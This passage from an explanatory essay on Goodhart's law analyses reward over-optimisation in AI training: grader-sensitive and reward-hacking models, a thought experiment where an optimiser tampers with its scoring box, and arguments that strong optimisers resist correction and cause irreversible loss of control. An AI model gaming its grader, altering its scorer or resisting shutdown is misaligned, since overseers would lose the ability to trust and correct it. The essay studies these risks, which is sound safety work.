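To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. A change between checkpoints is therefore more convincing than a single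 measurement showing that a model favours its grader.

Further training can make a model more sensitive to the grader without a more capable starting model. The researchers also compared two open models with versions that others had trained further to reward-hack. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

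Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Representing the grader was apparently helping the model earn reward, which connects the claim about motive to the claim about training.

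However, a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader may not maximise the actual proxy reward. In these experiments, the beliefs were deliberately false. Even a model that tries hard to satisfy its grader will earn a low proxy reward if it is wrong about what the grader rewards, and in deployment there may be no grader. To predict such a model's behaviour, we would need to know what it believes about its grader as well as which policy maximises the proxy.

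## Which idealisations can be defended, and for what?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems come closer to a perfect optimiser. But some researchers study perfect optimisers to find out which parts of a problem nobody understands yet, a purpose that doesn't depend on the answer. In their method, *unbounded analysis*, they work out what a program would do with unlimited computing power.

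MIRI (2015) defended this method with a thought experiment in which someone has a computer the size of Jupiter, some robotic factories and the simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew what program to write even for that computer, so the obstacle couldn't have been a lack of computing power.

Chess shows how an idealised program can remove a conceptual obstacle. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine's steps follow from one another by necessity and chess moves don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer could run it, and a practical program didn't beat the world champion until the 1990s. But MIRI argues that someone who lacked the idea of searching a tree of moves probably wasn't ready to write a practical program either.

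The same post gives an example directly relevant to proxy rewards. A box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, a program could consider every hypothesis about how the box works and choose the answers that earn the highest score. This works if the box is indestructible, but otherwise the highest-scoring plan is very likely to be opening the box and altering it so that it always gives the top score.

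### What failure with unlimited power rules out

Unbounded analysis relies on the fact that any program that runs on a small computer also runs on a large one. So if no program solves a problem on the large computer, none solves it on the small one.

In the comments on the post, Jacob Cannell objected that more computing power might make the problem harder, because a system with enormous power would try to predict the distant future, where the possibilities multiply and become almost impossible to evaluate. MIRI replied that with extra power "you can always just… not use it".

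That reply is correct, but it also limits what theorems about perfect optimisers can show. A Jupiter-sized computer could still run best-of-6. At the railway junction, exact maximisation always causes a crash, while best-of-6 improves on the reference policy. The crash therefore shows only that one program the computer could run fails. To show that no limited method can work, a theorem would have to cover every program, including those that deliberately stop early.

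A problem that nobody knows how to solve may still have a solution, and a search can find one before anyone understands it. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions did without the built-in capacitors and used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI uses this case as a warning, since the circuit would fail away from that computer, and a simulated test that left out radio waves wouldn't have revealed the trick. But the circuit did work where it was built. Similarly, language models can now reason about carbon atoms and chemical bonds, although nobody first solved the problem of the diamond-making program. Unbounded analysis can show that understanding is missing, but it is a poor guide to what people will manage to build without it.

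The idealisation can also direct attention to the wrong problem. Another commenter pointed out that a system with infinite computing power can replace all its rough descriptions of the world with one perfectly detailed model. A real system has to keep several models and switch between them, so it raises different questions about how to define a goal.

### Two tests for a design

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky bases a design rule on unbounded analysis. Designers should ask what their system would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would cause a disaster, only its limited knowledge or ability is preventing one, and Yudkowsky asks why anyone would write such a program.

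Some forms of limited optimisation pass this test. If the proxy never undervalues an option, the cap on a quantiliser's expected harm holds however well the quantiliser ranks the options, because the cap is part of the selection rule. By contrast, a chatbot that is safe only because it hasn't discovered a hack could become unsafe as it grows more capable.

A design also has to work when the optimiser is imperfect. Conjecture, an AI safety company, discusses this requirement using Scott Garrabrant's term, "robustness to scaling down". A correct reward can fail to meet it. In Shang and colleagues' example, a perfect optimiser would choose the best output immediately, but ordinary training on the same correct reward stalls on a mediocre one. A developer who used only Yudkowsky's test would approve that reward without learning that training might take far too long.

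### The limit of a property and the system at the limit

Both tests compare a real system with an ideal one, and it isn't always clear what the ideal system is. Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) helps by distinguishing an *approximation*, which is an inexact description of a real system, from an *idealisation*, which is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. For a stone falling through thin air, the formula "speed equals gravity times time" is an approximation. A stone falling through a vacuum is an idealisation, because the formula describes it exactly.

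Anyone can turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the description and forgetting the imaginary system. Going the other way may fail. Norton illustrates this by stretching or enlarging a sphere of radius 1 without limit and following the ratio of its surface area to its volume:

| Change to the sphere | Ratio approaches | Ratio for the shape at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch it into a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends | 2 | 2, for an infinite cylinder |
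| Stretch it into an ellipsoid | 2.36 | 2, for an infinite cylinder |
| Enlarge it equally in all directions | 0 | None, because no infinite sphere exists |

A long ellipsoid has a ratio close to 2.36. Someone who studied the infinite cylinder instead, because the ellipsoid approaches that shape as it gets longer, would get the wrong ratio.

Kwa and colleagues' result about heavy tails has the same structure as the ellipsoid. As the score threshold in the earlier example rises, the policies approach the reference policy, while their average proxy reward stays about 15 above its starting value. The gain therefore has a limit of 15, but no policy gains 15 at a KL divergence of zero, because the only policy at zero divergence is the reference policy, whose gain is zero.

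Exact maximisation can also differ from the limit of increasingly strong optimisation. Suppose two responses tie for the highest proxy reward, and the reference policy gives one nine times the probability of the other. A Boltzmann optimiser keeps that ratio at every pressure, so in the limit it chooses the likelier response 90% of the time. An exact maximiser may always choose the other one. If the less likely response is a disaster, a theorem about exact maximisers has to allow for a 100% chance of disaster, while the limit of the Boltzmann policies has a 10% chance.

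### Unbounded rewards on finite strings

Norton's main example, from physics, suggests how theorems about unbounded rewards might apply to a language model, even though it can write only finitely many responses. In statistical mechanics, a perfectly sharp change from one phase to another, such as from ice to water, requires infinitely many particles. A real sample has finitely many, so its change must be very slightly gradual, but the sharp change is an excellent approximation for a large sample. Norton argues that where the infinite and finite systems disagree, physicists should and do correct the infinite one.

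The size of the reward range matters more than its being finite. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the earlier KL bound implies that K nats of divergence can change the average reward by at most R·√(K/2). With a range of 100, raising the average reward by 15 therefore needs at least 0.045 nats. With a range of 10 million, the minimum is less than 10⁻¹¹ nats, so the bound offers no practical protection.

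The finite system can behave in the opposite way from the infinite one under extreme optimisation pressure. For example, capping a heavy-tailed error made extreme selection perfect instead of useless. But a search over 1,000 responses would almost never reach the scores where this happens, so the infinite model is still the better approximation for that search.

### Order of limits

Many limit results involve two quantities that can grow, and the answer may depend on which grows first. The preference-data law from Aouad and colleagues is a clear case, since the possible gain depends on both the KL budget and the amount of useful data, pM (the number of comparisons, M, times the share of responses that suit a given prompt, p). The table shows the largest gain the law allows when the gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1:

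| KL budget in nats | pM = 100 | pM = 10,000 | pM = 1 million | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 3.26 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 32 | 3.26 | 4.45 | 5.39 | 8.00 |
| 128 | 3.26 | 4.45 | 5.39 | 16.00 |

With a fixed amount of data, a larger budget eventually stops helping. If the data grow without limit before the budget does, the possible gain keeps rising with the budget. A developer who has finished collecting labels but can easily draw more responses is in the fixed-data case. To keep benefiting from a larger budget, the developer would need about 2.7 times as many comparisons for each extra nat of budget.

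The accuracy of a proxy and the pressure on it also have to be put in order. Cross and colleagues' catastrophic proxies can pass a test of any strictness, because the theorem fixes the test and then lets the pressure go to infinity. In the earlier example, the proxy has a narrow spike over the worst state. A stricter test forces the spike to be narrower, and a Boltzmann optimiser then needs more pressure to find it:

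| Share of states covered by the spike | Pressure k at which half the probability is in the spike |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 2,350 |
| 1 in 100 million | About 4,300 |
| 1 in a trillion | About 6,200 |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Boltzmann optimiser with optimisation pressure k can multiply the probability of any group of states by at most eᵏ. The danger therefore goes to zero as the test for approving a proxy gets stricter, provided k stays fixed. If k grows while the test stays fixed, some proxy that passed the test leads to disaster. A developer who approves a proxy and then keeps increasing k is in this second case.

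### Five idealisations and four uses

A theorem that relies on an idealisation might still show that a claimed safety guarantee is false. It might predict whether more optimisation will help or harm, or how much and when. It might also suggest a rule for designing systems. These uses need different degrees of realism:

| Idealisation | Denying a guarantee | Predicting direction | Predicting size or timing | Design rule |
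|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximisation | Yes, if the guarantee covers any amount of pressure | Only an eventual decline | No | Test the design at full pressure |
| Unbounded reward | Yes, if the real range is very large | Only where the model fits the real scores | No | Limit what one response can earn |
| Full knowledge of the environment | Yes, if the guarantee covers any level of knowledge | No | No | Don't rely on ignorance |
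| Independent error | Yes, for guarantees of lasting improvement | Only with evidence of independence | Sometimes, within the tested range | Shrink noisy scores |
| Fixed proxy | Yes, if nobody will revise the proxy | Only within one training run | No | Revise the proxy or stop |

Exact maximisation is easiest to defend as a source of counterexamples. If a developer claims that a proxy is safe however hard a system optimises it, one disaster under a perfect optimiser refutes the claim. That disaster doesn't refute a claim about a 0.1-quantiliser, which does well on the same spiked proxy. As a forecast, exact maximisation supports only a modest inference. If the true reward at the limit is below its present level, and the process continues towards that limit, the true reward must fall at some point on the way. The limit doesn't determine that point, which in the junction example depends on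 how rare the crash is at the start.

Assuming unbounded reward is harder to defend when the conclusion is about infinity. A world with a worst state can't get worse forever, so a theorem in which the true reward goes to minus infinity can't be used to predict the size of a real loss. A finite loss can still matter, though, and the heavy-tail theorems describe a real danger when a few rare responses can earn enormous scores. Capping the proxy reward is a sensible precaution when training uses a KL penalty, because it limits how much a rare response can add to the average, but training can then no longer distinguish between responses that would score above the cap.

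Assuming that the system knows its whole environment doesn't consistently overstate or understate harm, because ignorance can cause harm as well as prevent it. An agent that doesn't know it can open the scoring box will answer the questions honestly. But the grid-world agent that kept entering a pit did so because it hadn't learned that the goal was worth more, even under its faulty reward. The assumption does support Yudkowsky's advice not to depend on a system's ignorance. A commenter on MIRI's post suggested going further and proving safety properties that depend explicitly on a system's resources. For instance, a system might become less certain about its goals as its model of the world grew, and act more cautiously until it had received more training. This would replace the all-knowing agent with a series of limited ones, though the commenter offered only a sketch.

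Independent error is an assumption about the proxy, not the optimiser. It is optimistic in one respect, since selecting on such a proxy can't reduce the average true reward below its starting value. If heavy-tailed errors can wipe out the gains even under this assumption, independence alone can't guarantee lasting improvement. The encouraging results for light-tailed errors are less useful as guarantees, because a real scorer's errors may well depend on quality. But independence is the only one of the five assumptions that readily gives usable numbers. If the errors and the true reward are both roughly normal, a developer can estimate their variances from labelled responses, predict the true reward at each score and check the predictions against new labels. The predictions are untested once optimisation produces scores outside the range covered by the labelled responses.

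A fixed proxy is often not an idealisation, because many training runs use one reward from beginning to end. Theorems about fixed proxies describe these runs fairly well. They describe organisations less well, because people can change a measure that has stopped working. Neth also mentions using several proxies and requiring good results on all of them, but this fails if none of them covers something that matters. In public policy, Neth notes, there may be legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a failing proxy, and the theorems fit better where an institution cannot change its target.

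### Should developers fix a limit in advance?

If theorems about the limit can't say when harm begins, developers could wait for signs of it or choose a stopping point beforehand. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a limit in advance. They begin by rejecting what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its stated objective. They identify three sources of error:

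- *Approximation error* arises because the model can't represent the ideal solution.
- *Estimation error* arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will face.
- *Optimisation error* arises because training doesn't find the best model for those data.

The objective is also an imperfect statement of what the developer wants. Maier and colleagues draw on El-Mhamdi and Hoang and on Majka and El-Mhamdi to argue that strong optimisation does harm when the gap between proxy and goal has a heavy enough tail. Because nobody can write down the goal, nobody can measure that tail or predict where the harm begins. For general-purpose agents, Maier and colleagues expect the eventual result to be an irreversible loss of control, because gaining resources and resisting correction help with almost any objective. They conclude that optimisation needs a principled limit.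 Developers could stop early to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

Maier and colleagues mistakenly state that none of the three errors can be negative, and that a model satisfies its objective only if all three are zero. They measure every error by performance in the real world, where the model that fits the training data best may do worse than one whose training stopped early. Suppose the ideal solution has a real-world loss of 0.10, the best model of the chosen type 0.12, the model that fits the training data best 0.20, and the model that training actually produces 0.15. The approximation error is then 0.02, the estimation error 0.08 and the optimisation error −0.05. Their conclusion that no real model satisfies its objective exactly is still very plausible, since the errors would have to cancel perfectly. But incomplete optimisation can bring a model closer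 to what the developer wants, which supports the case for early stopping.

Arguing from imperfect models to Goodhart's law is harder. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that approximation and optimisation errors leave the objective unchanged. These errors make the model worse at pursuing the proxy, which can protect against harm when the proxy's maximum is a disaster. If no model satisfies its objective, no model is the perfect optimiser in the theorems. This isn't very reassuring, because an optimiser that is far from perfect can still do great harm, as it does at the junction.

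Maier and colleagues' claim that strongly harmful optimisation is a "plausible default" also has less support than it seems to. If nobody can measure the tail of the error, nobody knows that it is heavy. They reply that the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out, which is a reason for concern but not an estimate of the tail. Even knowing the tail wouldn't settle whether optimisation is strongly harmful, as the junction example shows with its light-tailed error.

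### Can anyone find the breaking point beforehand?

The statement that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is true of someone who has only the proxy. Additional information can narrow it down:

| Method | Information it needs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule | An upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward | A stopping point before any decline, often at a high cost in true reward |
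| Gao and colleagues' fitted curves | Gold rewards at several levels of pressure | An estimate of the peak for that proxy and method |
| Aouad and colleagues' data law | The number of comparisons and how far they apply to new prompts | A rough KL budget |

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in proportion to ln(pM). They argue that a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With 10,000 comparisons and p equal to 0.1, the gain they can guarantee keeps growing until about 2.6 nats, and their upper limit on the gain stops rising at 7.6. This interval is wide, but a developer could calculate it before training. However, p is a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another, and Aouad and colleagues don't say how to measure it for a real model.

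Fitted curves can be useful for prediction. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula held well beyond the range they used to choose it, and because its peak is broad, a moderate overshoot lowers the gold reward only slightly. But the gold reward is only a stand-in for human judgement, and the early part of a curve may not show a rare disaster.

None of these methods derives the timing from a limit result. Long-run results give no rates, as Neth points out, so a theorem about eventual harm can't show whether the next training run is safe or dangerous.

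The proposed safety margin is also hard to apply if developers have no idea where the true reward peaks, because they can't know whether they have stopped 10% before that point or 10% after it. Limits that don't depend on the peak's location, such as a quantiliser's cap on harm, are easier to justify.

Restricting the model's capacity has less support. Larger networks found more harmful policies in Pan and colleagues' simulations, but the performance of Rafailov and colleagues' smallest language model began to decline almost immediately. A small model may be very good at a simple hack even if it can't carry out a complicated one.

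### When waiting for harm is too late

The alternative is Neth's rule of stopping when things start getting worse. Even if people notice a decline, they may not know its cause. A natural disaster or a hostile competitor could lower the true reward while the optimiser was still doing good, and stopping would then make matters worse. With an AI system, the rule also works only if the system lets people switch it off.

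The choice between this rule and a limit set in advance depends heavily on whether people can undo the harm. Suppose one more round of optimisation has a 99% chance of adding 1 to the true reward and a 1% chance of setting off a failure. If people can notice and repair the failure at a cost of 5, the round is worth 0.94 on average. If the failure is permanent and costs 200, the round is worth −1.01. These invented figures show why Maier and colleagues' conclusion relies more on the claim that loss of control is irreversible than on the mathematics of Goodhart's law. A developer can withdraw an update that has made a chatbot too flattering, as OpenAI did, but would have to set the limit before training a system that could prevent its own withdrawal.
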